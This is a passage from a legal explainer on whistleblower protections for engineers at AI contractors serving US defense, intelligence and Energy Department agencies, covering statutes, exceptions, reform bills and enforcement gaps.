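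- **March 30, 2029.** Her two years to sue end, if she relied on the 210-day limit. An earlier denial would have started the two years sooner.

The inspector general can ask her for up to 180 more days. If she agreed to the full extension, the report would be due on August 27, 2027, and she might have to wait until September 26 to sue. She can refuse, but an investigator who runs out of time to gather the evidence is less likely to find in her favor.

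The three-year deadline is far longer than the few months that Sarbanes-Oxley and the pending AI Whistleblower Protection Act allow. The inspector general must investigate unless the complaint is frivolous, does not allege a prohibited reprisal, or raises a matter already addressed in another federal or state proceeding that the engineer started. An engineer who first takes the same dismissal to a California agency may therefore lose the federal investigation.

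While the case is open, the inspector general cannot release information about the engineer unless she consents, the investigation requires it, or the Privacy Act or another federal law allows or requires it. The civilian contractor statute has the same rule (U.S. Code, 2025). The rule does not keep her name from her employer, who would need it to respond to a complaint about her dismissal.

The agency head can order the company to stop the reprisal, give the engineer her job back with back pay and other compensation, and pay her legal costs. Since December 2024, the agency head has also had to notify her of the decision in writing. The company has 60 days to challenge an order in a federal appeals court, but it must obey in the meantime unless the court suspends the order. If it doesn't, the agency head must sue to enforce the order, and the engineer can join that suit or bring her own.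 The court can then award exemplary damages to punish the company, in addition to compensating her. Unlike Dodd-Frank, the statute does not double back pay.

Most of this depends on an agency head who may not want to rule against the supplier of a system the department relies on. The engineer's right to sue addresses that problem because a court considers the case afresh. Either side can demand a jury, which the civilian analyst never gets, and the court applies the same contributing-factor test as the analyst's tribunal. But the company can show the jury an inspector general's finding against the engineer, or the agency's denial, so a weak investigation can still damage her case.

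If her employment contract has an arbitration clause, a private arbitrator may hear her case behind closed doors instead of a jury hearing it in court. The defense contractor statute forbids any agreement that waives its "rights and remedies". But in *Robertson v. Intratek Computer* (2020), a federal appeals court held that the same words in the civilian contractor statute did not invalidate an agreement to arbitrate. The court reasoned that the employee had given up only the right to sue in court, because an arbitrator could still award everything the statute provides.

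Another gap arises if, for example, an Army official embarrassed by the engineer's objection asks the company to remove her. A reprisal by the company is unlawful even if an official requested it, unless the request is a "nondiscretionary directive" within the official's authority. Some contracts let the government order a named worker off the job, and an order under such a clause might qualify. If it did, she would have no claim against the company. She cannot sue the official under this statute either. At most, the agency head can consider disciplining him.

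### The intelligence exception

The exception is in subsection (e) of the defense contractor statute and subsection (f) of the civilian one. It has two parts. First, the statute "shall not apply to any element of the intelligence community". Second, it does not apply to a disclosure by someone who works for a contractor or subcontractor of such an element if the disclosure:

- "relates to an activity of an element of the intelligence community"; or
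- "was discovered during contract, subcontract, grantee, or subgrantee services provided to" such an element.

Both grounds for the exception apply to the engineer at the NSA. Her company is a contractor of an intelligence agency, she found the fault while serving that agency, and her report concerns how its staff read intelligence. The exception applies even though the fault is an ordinary software defect, the report contains nothing classified, and she took it only to her company's compliance office. She therefore cannot use the procedure described above and has to rely on the separate intelligence contractor statute.

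An engineer at the Army's Intelligence and Security Command is in much the same position as one at the NSA, because the law that defines the intelligence community includes the Army's "intelligence elements". But the law does not define that phrase, and lawyers could disagree about whether it covers the small intelligence staff who brief the commander on the enemy in many combat units. The name on the contract may not settle the question, since an ordinary Army contracting office can buy services that an intelligence unit then uses.

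The exception could even reach the engineer at the logistics command. The second part depends on whether her employer is a contractor of an intelligence element, and a large AI company with one NSA contract counts as one even when it is working for other agencies. She did not find the fault while serving an intelligence agency, so the second bullet does not apply. But the model may be summarizing Defense Intelligence Agency reports, and the wording is broad enough for the company to argue that a complaint about garbled summaries "relates to an activity" of that agency. Her lawyer would answer that the complaint is about the company's software and that the agency's only role was to write the original reports accurately. That seems the better reading, because otherwise the exception would cover nearly any AI system that handles intelligence reports, whoever used it.

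Where an engineer finds the evidence can matter as much as what it is. Suppose she supports the same model at the NSA on Mondays and at the Army command the rest of the week. If she first spots the merged reports at the NSA, the company will say she discovered the problem there, even if the Army users face the greater danger. If she finds it independently in the Army's logs, she has a much better case. It would therefore help her to keep a record of which system she was using, within that system's security rules.

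Congress added the exception to the original law in the defense act for fiscal 2013, which also extended the law's protection to subcontractors' employees. The defense contractor statute already gives a jury trial to people who work on secret and top secret systems outside the intelligence community. Their cases raise the same difficulty as intelligence cases, which weakens one argument for the exception, that intelligence agencies cannot let a jury hear about their programs. Repeal would not have to weaken secrecy either, because a separate clause keeps the civilian contractor statute from creating any right to disclose classified information that other law does not provide.

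### Other transactions

The Army engineer's case also assumed that her company had a contract. In June 2025, the Defense Department gave OpenAI a prototype agreement worth up to $200 million, and in July it announced awards with the same ceiling for Anthropic, Google and xAI. These awards were "other transactions," which the authorizing law describes as transactions other than contracts, cooperative agreements and grants.

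The defense contractor statute defines a contractor as "a person awarded a contract with an agency" and a grantee as a person awarded a grant. If an other transaction is neither a contract nor a grant, a company that holds only other transactions is neither a contractor nor a grantee, and the statute does not protect its employees.

Her lawyer can reply that an other transaction is a binding exchange of promises for money, which most people would call a contract, and that the whistleblower statute does not limit the word to procurement contracts. Courts also tend to read worker-protection laws generously. But Congress has named other kinds of agreement when it wanted to include them. It added employees of grantees to the ban on reprisal in 2014, and it has not added other transactions, although the department was already using them by then. On the text alone, the company probably has the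 stronger argument.

The other reply does not require answering the question. A large AI company may have an ordinary department contract elsewhere, which would make it a contractor. The statute protects "an employee of a contractor" without requiring that she work on the contract. Four of the five protected subjects concern the department's contracts, grants or funds, but the text of the danger category has no such limit. An engineer on an other transaction could therefore argue that working for a contractor and reporting a danger is enough. The same argument would also help a colleague who sells the model to insurers.

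A court might find that Congress did not intend so broad a result. When the House passed its reform bill in July, House Oversight Democrats' *Ranking Member Robert Garcia and Chairman James Comer Pass Bipartisan Bill* (2026) described the category as danger "related to a contract or grant". Neither the statute nor the bill attaches those words to danger, but a judge could adopt the same reading.

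Appeals courts do not appear to have settled the point. An engineer can still file a complaint. If the inspector general rejects it because the agreement is not a contract, and the agency denies relief or lets the 210 days pass, she can ask a judge to decide. The department could remove the doubt by writing equivalent protections into each other transaction agreement, since the parties negotiate most of the terms. Those protections alone would not give her the right to a jury trial.

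An engineer's legal position may also change without her changing jobs. A successful prototype can lead to a production agreement, which may be a regular contract or a second "other transaction" agreement. The Pentagon's May 2026 announcement uses the word "agreements", which could mean either.

### Companies that supply a model to another contractor

Some developers reach classified networks through another company's product, as Anthropic did through Palantir. The defense contractor statute covers subcontractors' employees but does not define "subcontractor." Federal procurement rules broadly define the term to include any supplier that furnishes goods or services to a prime contractor or another subcontractor. That definition covers a developer that adapts its model for Palantir's military customers and sends engineers to maintain it.

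A developer that only sells standard access is harder to classify. If Palantir buys the same service a bank would buy and uses it for all its customers, the developer can argue that it supplied Palantir's general business and did not help perform a government contract. An engineer who has worked on the classified version can use her timesheets to rebut this. An engineer at the developer's headquarters who finds the fault in the general model and has never heard of the military customer has a weaker case.

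The engineer's protection also depends on the prime contractor's agreement. If it is an other transaction, it may not count as a contract, and the developer may therefore not be a subcontractor. If it is an ordinary contract, the developer's engineer could have more protection when the developer is Palantir's subcontractor than when it has a direct agreement with the department. The statute requires the department to ensure that contractors and subcontractors inform their employees of these rights in writing, but an employee keeps the rights even if she never receives the notice.

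### The Energy Department's own program

At Los Alamos, the engineer can choose between two systems. The civilian contractor statute applies because Triad runs the laboratory under an Energy Department contract, and her company counts as a subcontractor if it supplies Triad for that work. She follows the same steps as under the defense contractor statute, except that she files her complaint with the Energy Department's inspector general. Congress introduced the civilian contractor statute in 2013 as a four-year trial and made it permanent in 2016.

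The department also has an older program for contractor employees (10 CFR Part 708). It covers contractors and subcontractors whose work relates to activities at sites the department owns or leases. An engineer who maintains the model on the Venado supercomputer should qualify, but one who improves it from an office in San Francisco may have to show that the work is related to activities at such a site.

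Part 708 is better for her in two ways. She can report to her employer without having to show that the manager who received the report was responsible for dealing with misconduct. She can also refuse to take part in an activity that would break a federal health or safety law, or that gives her a reasonable fear of serious injury to herself, her coworkers or the public. Such a fear can justify refusing even a lawful order. She must ask her employer to fix the problem before she refuses, and report it to the department or another listed recipient within 30 days of refusing.

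The procedure is faster but offers a smaller remedy. She has only 90 days to complain. If informal settlement fails, she can ask the department's Office of Hearings and Appeals for a hearing, with or without an investigation first. An administrative judge applies the contributing-factor test and can order reinstatement, back pay and legal costs. There is no jury, and the appeal stays inside the department.

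An engineer generally cannot pursue the same facts under Part 708 and another law at once. If she takes the quick Part 708 hearing, she may therefore give up her chance of a jury trial, and she has to choose within three months of losing her job. Part 708 also excludes a complaint if she improperly revealed classified information, including Restricted Data, while making her report.

The intelligence exception can also apply to her at Los Alamos, because the Energy Department's intelligence office uses the laboratories' expertise. If she found the fault while supporting that office, the civilian contractor statute would not protect her. She might still be able to use the department's program, because Part 708's list of excluded complaints does not mention intelligence work.

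### The reform bills

Both chambers of Congress passed bills in 2026 to strengthen the two contractor statutes. The bills share most of their wording and a title, the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act. The main difference for classified AI work is that the Senate voted twice to abolish the intelligence exception, while the House voted to keep it.

Senator Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, introduced S. 874 with Grassley in March 2025. The Senate passed it without objection on April 29, 2026. In the Congressional Record (2026) for that day, Peters argued that contractors' employees have weaker protection than either civil servants or other private-sector workers, and that loopholes have let federal officials retaliate "with absolutely no accountability".

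S. 874 had a serious drafting error. To replace the defense contractor statute's ban on waivers, it struck paragraph (7) of the enforcement subsection, but Congress had moved the ban to paragraph (8) in December 2024 when it inserted a new paragraph. Paragraph (7) now contains the burden of proof, so the bill, which was intended to help defense contractors' employees, would have deleted the contributing-factor test for them. The committee version, the U.S. Senate's *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2025* (2025), has the same error.

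Three weeks later, on May 21, the Senate passed S. 4631, again without objection. The text in Congress.wiki (2026) is almost identical but strikes paragraph (8). The House bill, H.R. 5578, also has the right paragraph number. A House committee approved it 44 to 0 in December 2025, according to Plural Policy's *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2025* (2025), and the full House passed it by voice vote on July 20, 2026.

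| Subject | Law now | S. 874 (April) | S. 4631 (May) | H.R. 5578 (July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence exception | In force | Repeals it | Repeals it | Keeps it |
| Refusing an unlawful order | No protection | Protects refusal | Protects refusal | Protects refusal |
| Official asks for a reprisal | Company may have a defense if the request was a binding directive | No official has authority to ask | No official has authority to ask | No official has authority to ask |
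| Discipline for that official | Agency head can consider it | Agency head can propose it | Agency head can propose it | Agency head can propose it |
| Arbitration agreements | Appeals court has enforced one | Cannot waive the right to court | Cannot waive the right to court | Cannot waive the right to court |
| Contributing-factor test for defense contractors | In force | Deletes it, apparently by mistake | Keeps it | Keeps it |
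| Other transactions | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The right to refuse would help the Army engineer if her manager ordered her to sign a status report that left out the fault and signing it would break a contracting rule. But she would have to be correct about the law. A worker who makes a disclosure needs only a reasonable belief, whereas the new clause covers refusal of an order that "would require" her to violate a law, rule or regulation. Peters told the Senate that the clause covers actions employees "believe" are illegal, but the text does not go that far. The clause also would not excuse her from lawful work she considered reckless, although Part 708 sometimes can.

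All three bills respond to the *Robertson* decision by adding "forum" to the list of what an employee cannot waive and by naming arbitration agreements made before a dispute. An earlier draft of S. 874 also declared such agreements invalid, but the committee removed that sentence. The bills protect contractors and subcontractors themselves, so a self-employed engineer hired by an AI company for a classified project could bring her own claim. They also protect former employees who made their disclosure before leaving.

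Repealing the exception would let the NSA engineer complain to the Defense Department's inspector general and eventually seek a jury trial, on the same timetable as her colleague at the Army command. The Senate bills go further by naming intelligence agencies in the definition of a "protected individual", though awkwardly, in a list of governments that might themselves be contractors. Repeal would not create new channels for disclosing classified information. It also would not help an engineer whose company works only under other transaction agreements, because all three bills leave the definition of a contract unchanged.

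The House did not explain in its floor debate why it kept the exception. In the short discussion recorded in the Congressional Record (2026) for July 20, a Republican and a Democrat both supported the bill, and neither mentioned intelligence agencies. FedManager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors* noted that the House bill leaves out intelligence contractors and that the chambers would have to settle their differences before a bill could reach the president.

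They had not done so by the end of November. The House took up S. 4631 on November 30 under a procedure for bills with wide support, which limits debate and requires a two-thirds vote. Members backed the bill in a voice vote. Representative Glenn Grothman, the Wisconsin Republican in charge of the bill, then objected that too few members were present, and the chair postponed the vote, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill Held* (2026). Members often make that objection to get a recorded vote, and Grothman had spoken for the bill, so the delay probably did not signal opposition.

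Newsroom America's *House Returns Week of November 30 With Whistleblower, Transplant and Affordability Bills* (2026) lists S. 4631 "as amended" in the week's schedule, which means the House was considering a changed version of the Senate's text. The amendment may restore the intelligence exception, as in the House's own bill, or change something else. Either way, the Senate would have to agree to it before the current Congress ends in January.

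The annual defense bill is another possible route, and Congress has used it for most past changes to the defense contractor statute. The House passed its fiscal 2027 version 216 to 212 in July, but a 50 to 46 vote in the Senate was not enough to bring that chamber's version to the floor, according to POGO, a government watchdog group. In September, POGO expected negotiators to work from the House bill and the Senate committee's draft. The House Intelligence Committee also approved an intelligence authorization bill in July. *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* (Vance, 2026) lists AI and oversight reforms among the bill's priorities. If negotiators put the contractor provisions into either bill, they will have to choose between the two chambers' positions on the exception.

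## The separate statute for intelligence contractors

The engineer at the NSA has to rely on the intelligence contractor statute (50 U.S.C. 3234). In some ways it protects her better than the defense contractor statute protects her colleague at the Army command, because it covers more kinds of complaint and plainly covers what she tells her own manager. But Congress left enforcement to the president, and nobody in the process presidents set up can order her company to rehire her.

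### What the statute covers

The current text of *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community* protects employees of contractors and subcontractors that serve the CIA, the NSA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, either of the two satellite intelligence agencies, or the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The president can add other units whose principal function is foreign intelligence or counterintelligence.

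The engineer can report most of the same things as her colleague at the Army command, including a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Unlike her colleague, she can report a breach of any federal law, or an abuse of authority, without linking it to a contract. She can also report ordinary mismanagement, whereas the defense contractor statute requires "gross" mismanagement of a contract or grant. Her manager knows that the model's output contains made-up places and times, and he wants to keep this from the customer until the renewal. She could reasonably call that mismanagement without showing that the fault is dangerous.

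She is also on firmer ground about whom she told. The statute protects a disclosure to a supervisor in her direct chain of command, so her written objection to her manager counts. It counts even if the manager took part in the mismanagement she is reporting, and even if finding faults is her job. She could also have gone to:

- a supervisor at the company or the agency who is responsible for the subject, or the head of either;
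- the appropriate inspector general, or the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, who works across all 18 organizations;
- the Director of National Intelligence;
- either congressional intelligence committee, or one of its members.

The statute's list of recipients omits some people who could receive a report from an engineer on an Army contract. An engineer on an intelligence contract can report to her own senator only if he or she sits on the intelligence committee. A compliance analyst who supervises nobody may not count, so the safest recipient inside the company differs between the two contracts.

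The ban covers dismissal, demotion, pay decisions and any other significant change in duties or working conditions, so it covers the company's decisions to take her off the project and to dismiss her. The statute does not define "contractor", whereas the defense contractor statute limits the term to a person "awarded a contract". The lack of a definition may help an engineer whose company has only an other transaction with the NSA.

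### The Snowden dispute

None of this existed in June 2013, when newspapers began publishing NSA documents that Edward Snowden had given to journalists. Snowden had been working at the agency for the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton. Hillary Clinton later said that he could have had whistleblower protection if he had used the proper channels. The Intercept called that incorrect. The dispute has continued because one side tends to address whether he had anyone to tell, and the other whether the law would have protected him afterwards.

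The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 let contractors' employees take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general and from there to the congressional intelligence committees. Despite its name, the act did not ban reprisal. Perry (2014) explained in *Intelligence Whistleblower Protections*, a Congressional Research Service report, that employees punished for using this procedure had no recourse except to use it again to tell the committees about the punishment.

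President Obama had banned reprisals in intelligence agencies in October 2012, but Perry concluded that the order appeared to cover only government employees. It also gave agencies 270 days to certify their procedures for reviewing complaints. That period ended on July 7, 2013, a month after the first newspaper stories.

The defense authorization act for fiscal 2008 amended the defense contractor statute to let employees of NSA contractors take reprisal claims to a jury. Congress ended that right in the act for fiscal 2013, but the change took effect only on July 1, 2013, so the older version may still have covered Snowden that spring. It probably would not have helped him, because it protected reports about defense contracts, wasted money and dangers to health or safety, while he objected to surveillance programs that a secret court had approved.

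Clinton was therefore wrong about the protection, although a lawful channel did exist. Snowden has said he raised concerns inside the agency, while the NSA said it found only one email, in which he asked a legal question. Today, a statute forbids a contractor to fire an employee for taking the same concerns to the NSA's inspector general, but she still has no protection if she gives classified documents to a newspaper.

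### Ten years of amendments

Congress wrote the current text in stages, and copies of earlier versions still circulate. The table shows how each version applies to the hypothetical engineer, who raised her objection only with her manager.

| Date | What Congress changed | Result for the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| July 2014 | Banned reprisal against employees of the listed agencies | No protection, because she works for a company |
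| January 2018 | Added contractor employees, but only for reports to senior officials, inspectors general and the intelligence committees | No protection, because she told only her manager |
| March 2022 | Added direct supervisors as recipients, banned threats, extended the ban on reprisal to agency officials, and reduced "gross mismanagement" to "mismanagement" | Protected |
| December 2022 | Added the employing company's head, and its supervisors responsible for the subject | Protected, even if she had gone around her manager |
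| December 2024 | Added the inspector general of the intelligence agency itself | Protected, and the NSA's own inspector general clearly counts |

The 2024 change removed doubt about which inspector general could receive a whistleblower's disclosure. The statute uses "agency" for the whole department that contains an intelligence body, which for the NSA is the Defense Department. Before the change, a company could have argued that only the Defense Department's inspector general was the right recipient.

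An engineer who looks up her rights may find an outdated version of the statute, because ODNI's *Selected Excerpts*, an official handout, prints the 2018 text. If she relied on it, she would wrongly conclude that telling her manager gave her no protection and that her company could lawfully threaten her. The text was unchanged as of April 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community*.

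### Enforcement by the president

The statute's only sentence on enforcement requires the president to provide for enforcement that is consistent, "to the fullest extent possible", with the way the government decides civil servants' whistleblower claims. The statute sets no deadline for investigations, lists no remedies and doesn't mention lawsuits.

No president has opened the Merit Systems Protection Board, the civil servants' tribunal, to intelligence contractors. Their process comes mainly from two executive documents.

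President Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 19 in 2012. Aftergood (2012), in *Obama Issues Directive on Intelligence Community Whistleblowers*, wrote that it followed Congress's continuing failure to extend the Whistleblower Protection Act to intelligence employees. The directive, *Protecting Whistleblowers with Access to Classified Information* (White House, 2012), requires each intelligence agency to have its inspector general review reprisal complaints. The inspector general may recommend reinstatement, back pay, damages and legal fees, and the agency head must "carefully consider" the recommendation. A closing clause states that the directive creates no right enforceable in court.

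Intelligence Community Directive 120 applies that order across the agencies. James Clapper, then the Director of National Intelligence, signed it in March 2014, and his office amended it in 2016, two years before Congress protected contractor employees from dismissal. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection* (2016) counts contractors' staff as "employees" only in the part on security clearances. The part on firings covers people serving in the agencies and contains no instructions for how an inspector general should review a private company's decision.

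Inspectors general have accepted contractors' complaints anyway. On its *Whistleblower Information* page, the NSA Office of the Inspector General mentions the 2018 extension to contractors and promises to investigate "all credible claims" of reprisal. ODNI also states that the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community may investigate a complaint from any intelligence community contractor. The engineer's complaint should therefore get some kind of review, although the rules for it were written with government staff in mind.

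Both directives appear to be in force. In June 2026, ODNI's *What Are My IC Protections?* cited them as current. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* listed Directive 120 in April, with a notice that all such policies were "under review for compliance with Executive direction". A president can revoke Directive 19 without Congress. The statute would then still require some form of enforcement, but the engineer would not know who should investigate her complaint, or how.

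The system also depends on inspectors general who are free to criticize the agencies they oversee. President Trump has fired nearly 20 of them, according to *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026). Some still publish unwelcome findings. In August 2026, the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of NSA's Implementation of Whistleblower Protection Provisions in Nondisclosure Agreements* (2026) examined five agreements the agency had written for its own use. Government Executive (2026) reported that four didn't mention whistleblower protections and the fifth lacked the current required wording. These omissions don't cancel anyone's statutory rights, but a person who signs such an agreement could easily believe she has none.

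### Whether the engineer can sue

The statute neither grants nor forbids a private lawsuit. Just Security wrote that the 2014 act "explicitly disallowed" private suits, but that description better fits the act's separate section on security clearances. An engineer's lawyer could therefore ask a judge to infer a right to sue, but the request would probably fail. Since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), federal courts have inferred such a right only where Congress meant to create both the right and a private remedy, and assigning enforcement to someone else suggests that Congress did not mean to create a private remedy.

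She could instead ask a court to make the inspector general act. A CIA employee known by the pseudonym James Pars tried this after seeking an investigation of his reprisal complaint for three years, according to Government Executive's *Judge Rejects CIA Whistleblower’s Bid for the Right to Advance His Case* (2018). He relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts compel action that an agency has unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed. Judge Trevor McFadden dismissed the case because the duty to investigate came from Directive 19, not from a statute.

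The engineer has a slightly better argument than Pars had, because Congress has since told the president to model enforcement on the civil service process. But that duty belongs to the president, and the Supreme Court has held that the Administrative Procedure Act does not cover the president's own actions.

Courts have also been reluctant to review personnel decisions at intelligence agencies. In *Blaney v. Gonzalez* (2021), a job applicant sued four NSA employees, claiming that the agency had withdrawn his conditional offer because he complained to its inspector general. A federal court in Maryland held that civil service law barred courts from reviewing such decisions. The engineer could argue that civil service law does not apply to a company's decision to fire its own employee.

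State law may offer her another way into court. The NSA is headquartered at Fort Meade, Maryland, and Maryland courts let employees sue over a firing that violates a clear public policy, unless the statute behind that policy provides its own remedy. A federal ban on reprisal that gives employees no right to sue seems to meet that test. But Maryland's highest court first recognized these claims in 1981, so she could lose hers if she worked on land where the state had ceded jurisdiction to the federal government before then. A company would also argue that Congress meant to keep intelligence contractors' disputes out of court altogether.

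### The external review panel

The engineer can ask for an external review panel of three inspectors general from other bodies if the NSA's inspector general rejects her complaint. Directive 19 created the panel, and Congress put it into law in December 2019 (50 U.S.C. 3236), so a president cannot abolish it alone. PolicyRisk's *Inspector General External Review Panel* shows that the section was still in force in April 2026.

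She has no right to a panel; the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community decides whether to convene one and normally chairs it. The office's 2020 instruction, *External Review Panel Procedures*, gives her 60 days to apply after the agency's final decision. The NSA's inspector general then has 30 days to hand over the file. Once the record is complete, the official handling her request has 90 days to look for a serious error of fact or law, new evidence or basic unfairness, and another 14 days to tell her the result. A panel has 270 days to finish, and the agency head has 90 more to respond. Even if nobody asks for extra documents, the process could take about eighteen months from the agency's final decision. The Army engineer, by comparison, can go to court 210 days after first filing her complaint.

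The panel applies the contributing-factor test and can decide on the written file. It must uphold the earlier decision unless it finds one of those four problems.

The procedures are also poorly suited to contractor employees. Their definitions cover these workers, but applicants are asked to name their "Federal Employing Agency", and the key question is whether "the agency" can prove it would have taken the same action anyway. At the NSA posting, a company fired the worker. The procedures do not specify who must produce the company's evidence or what happens if the company declines to cooperate.

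Even a unanimous external review panel cannot bind an engineer's employer. The panel can recommend that the agency head return a government employee to her old position. For anyone else, it may recommend "such other action as the external review panel considers appropriate". The agency head must consider the recommendation and report what he or she did about it, but can reject it. The statute does not let the agency head order a company to rehire or pay an engineer, whereas the defense contractor statute gives the Defense Department that power.

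The NSA could use its commercial leverage by telling the company that it wants the matter fixed before renewing the contract, and many contractors would comply. But the agency has little reason to apply that pressure if it wants to keep the model and its own staff found the engineer's complaint inconvenient.

### Orders from the agency and unlisted agencies

Suppose an NSA program official, acting under a clause in the contract, orders the company in writing to take the engineer off the project. This statute has the same exception for a "nondiscretionary directive" as the defense contractor statute, so the order may excuse the company for removing her from the project. It should not excuse the dismissal, unless the official also had the power to demand that and used it. The company could have moved her to a commercial team, though it will say that it had no other opening.

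An agency official who orders a reprisal may have broken the law even if the company that carried it out did not. Since March 2022 the statute has also forbidden agency employees to direct or recommend a reprisal against a contractor employee. Congress added that ban without rewriting the exception for directives, so a lawyer for the official could argue that the exception excuses everyone involved. Reading the exception to excuse only the company makes more sense, because otherwise an official could make a reprisal lawful by ordering it instead of asking for it.

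A note attached to the statute contains another exception. The ban on reprisal does not apply if an agency fires the person at the same time under certain national security powers and notifies the intelligence committees within 30 days. Under one of these powers, the director of the CIA can fire an employee after deciding that doing so serves the interests of the United States. The exception is a serious risk for a government analyst at the NSA. It probably does not apply to the engineer, because it lists only powers to end government employment and the NSA never employed her.

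The intelligence exception removes contractor employees at all 18 intelligence organizations from the defense and civilian contractor statutes, but the intelligence contractor statute names only six of those organizations. Neither set of laws may therefore protect an engineer who finds a fault while working for an unlisted organization, such as the Army's Intelligence and Security Command or the Treasury's intelligence office.

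An engineer is protected if the president has designated her unit as mainly an intelligence body, but she has no easy way to find out whether that has happened. The president cannot designate the FBI, because the statute expressly excludes it. Contractor employees there keep whatever rights they have under other laws. The Energy Department's own program for contractor employees might cover an engineer at its intelligence office.

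An engineer may also gain protection by reporting to the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community. The law that created that office separately bans reprisal for reports made to it, and ODNI describes the ban as covering contractors throughout the intelligence community. An engineer at an unlisted agency therefore has reason to consider reporting there, even if her manager seems sympathetic. This ban does not let her sue either.

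### The argument over court access

Robert Litt, then the top lawyer at ODNI, gave the government's best-known defense of the weaker system at a bar association meeting in 2015. He said that protecting contractors from being fired was "a little more complicated" because they do not work for the government, and the government has no direct authority over a company's firing decisions.

He described the law as it stood, but his point is a poor reason for keeping it that way. Congress routinely regulates private employers. For years before he spoke, it had let the Defense Department order contractors to reinstate whistleblowers, and in 2018 it made reprisal by intelligence contractors unlawful. But no person or court has the power to make those contractors comply.

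Secrecy is the more serious objection. To decide why a company fired an engineer working at the NSA, a court may need to know what she reported, which program it concerned and how the agency used the AI model. Her lawyer would want to question her colleagues, some of whom work undercover or on compartmented programs. Even a weak claim could force the agency to choose between revealing classified information and letting the company lose. An inspector general already has cleared investigators and secure offices.

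Advocates reply that some intelligence contractors' employees have had access to the courts before. From fiscal 2008 until the fiscal 2013 defense act changed the law, contractor employees at the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency could seek a jury trial. The 2009 economic stimulus law gave similar rights to CIA and other intelligence contractors whose pay came from stimulus money. Shanna Devine of the Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower advocacy group, told The Intercept that predictions of crowded courts and more leaks had been "red herrings" and that neither had happened. A council of federal inspectors general proposed permanently giving the same protections to employees of all government contractors. In 2015, Clapper told Senator Claire McCaskill that her bill to restore the rights of intelligence contractors should "absolutely" go forward.

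The small number of lawsuits in the record supports the advocates' argument that these cases would not crowd the courts. It is weaker evidence about secrecy, because it does not show how well a judge would handle a case about a highly classified program. The fact that cleared engineers outside the intelligence agencies can still seek a jury trial is better evidence on that point.

Congress could also give these workers a stronger remedy without a jury. It could let the NSA's director act on the inspector general's findings and order a company to reinstate an engineer and pay her, with a right of appeal for the company. That would answer Litt's point about authority and keep most of the evidence inside the agency. But the head of the agency she had complained about would still make the decision, which is the advocates' main reason for wanting a court.

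The Senate has passed bills that would allow court access by repealing the intelligence exception. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence has proposed a much smaller change for fiscal 2027. Section 306 of its bill would give inspectors general seven days to provide security guidance to a whistleblower who plans to contact the intelligence committees, according to the committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). That would help an engineer get her report to Congress sooner, but it would not help her if the company fired her for making it.

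## Which AI safety and ethics concerns are protected

An engineer who is covered by a statute and reports to an authorized person can still lose her case if the statute doesn't protect the kind of concern she reported. The statutes for defense, civilian and intelligence contractors cover much the same five categories, which Congress adapted from civil service law: violations of law, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, and substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. None of these mentions AI. They usually cover complaints about broken rules or misspent money, but usually not complaints about ethics or a distant catastrophe.

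### The five categories

A violation of law, rule or regulation is usually the easiest to establish, if the engineer can identify the rule. The Merit Systems Protection Board, the civil servants' tribunal, reads "rule" to include an agency's authoritative internal standards as well as published regulations, so a binding Pentagon directive should count. An AI company's ethics policy should not count, because the company wrote it for itself and can change it at will.

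Gross mismanagement is a management decision, or a failure to make one, that creates a substantial risk of serious harm to an agency's ability to do its job. If the complaint is about a lawful policy, the error must be so plain that reasonable people could not debate it, according to *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a decision by the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that has traditionally reviewed most of the board's decisions.

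The same opinion quotes the board's test for gross waste, which is spending that is "more than debatable" and significantly out of proportion to the benefit the government can reasonably expect. An agency's decision to pay $20 million for a model that does slightly better than a $5 million one is debatable, but it would hardly be debatable if the model could not run on the network the agency bought it for.

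The defense contractor statute, in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, defines abuse of authority as an "arbitrary and capricious exercise of authority" that is also inconsistent with the department's mission or with the successful performance of a contract or grant. An official who orders the engineer to delete bad test results to protect a favored supplier would probably meet both conditions. The board's definition for civil servants instead covers arbitrary uses of power that harm a person's rights or benefit the official or the official's friends. The intelligence contractor statute doesn't define the term, so the engineer at the NSA could argue for the board's definition, which would suit a complaint about surveillance better because it mentions rights.

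Substantial and specific danger is the only category that doesn't require a broken rule or a failure by an official or manager. It is therefore the natural category for many AI safety concerns, and courts have limited it more carefully than the others.

### What counts as a reasonable belief

The engineer doesn't have to be right, because all three statutes protect information she "reasonably believes" is evidence of one of these problems. In *Lachance v. White* (1999), the Federal Circuit asked whether a disinterested observer who knew the essential facts that the employee knew or could readily find out would reach the same conclusion. Congress later wrote that test into civil service law. The contractor statutes don't define the phrase, but courts and inspectors general usually use the same test.

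If the engineer in the hypothetical case checked 300 summaries against the original reports and found 9 merged ones, an observer with her logs would share her belief that the fault is real. Her belief would still be reasonable if the company later proved 4 of the 9 were correct. But if a colleague had told her that a new version fixed the problem, and she could have tested that version in an hour, her belief might no longer be reasonable.

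The test applies to the engineer's view of the law as well as her view of the model. She can misread a complicated procurement rule and still be protected, but she isn't protected if she calls something illegal only because it seems wrong to her.

### Danger and disagreement with policy

The main case on the danger category concerns police patrols. Teresa Chambers was chief of the US Park Police, which guards monuments and parkways around Washington. In 2003, the White House budget office decided not to seek more money for the force. Chambers discussed the effects with a *Washington Post* reporter and a House committee staff member. Her supervisor put her on leave that December, and the Interior Department dismissed her in July 2004.

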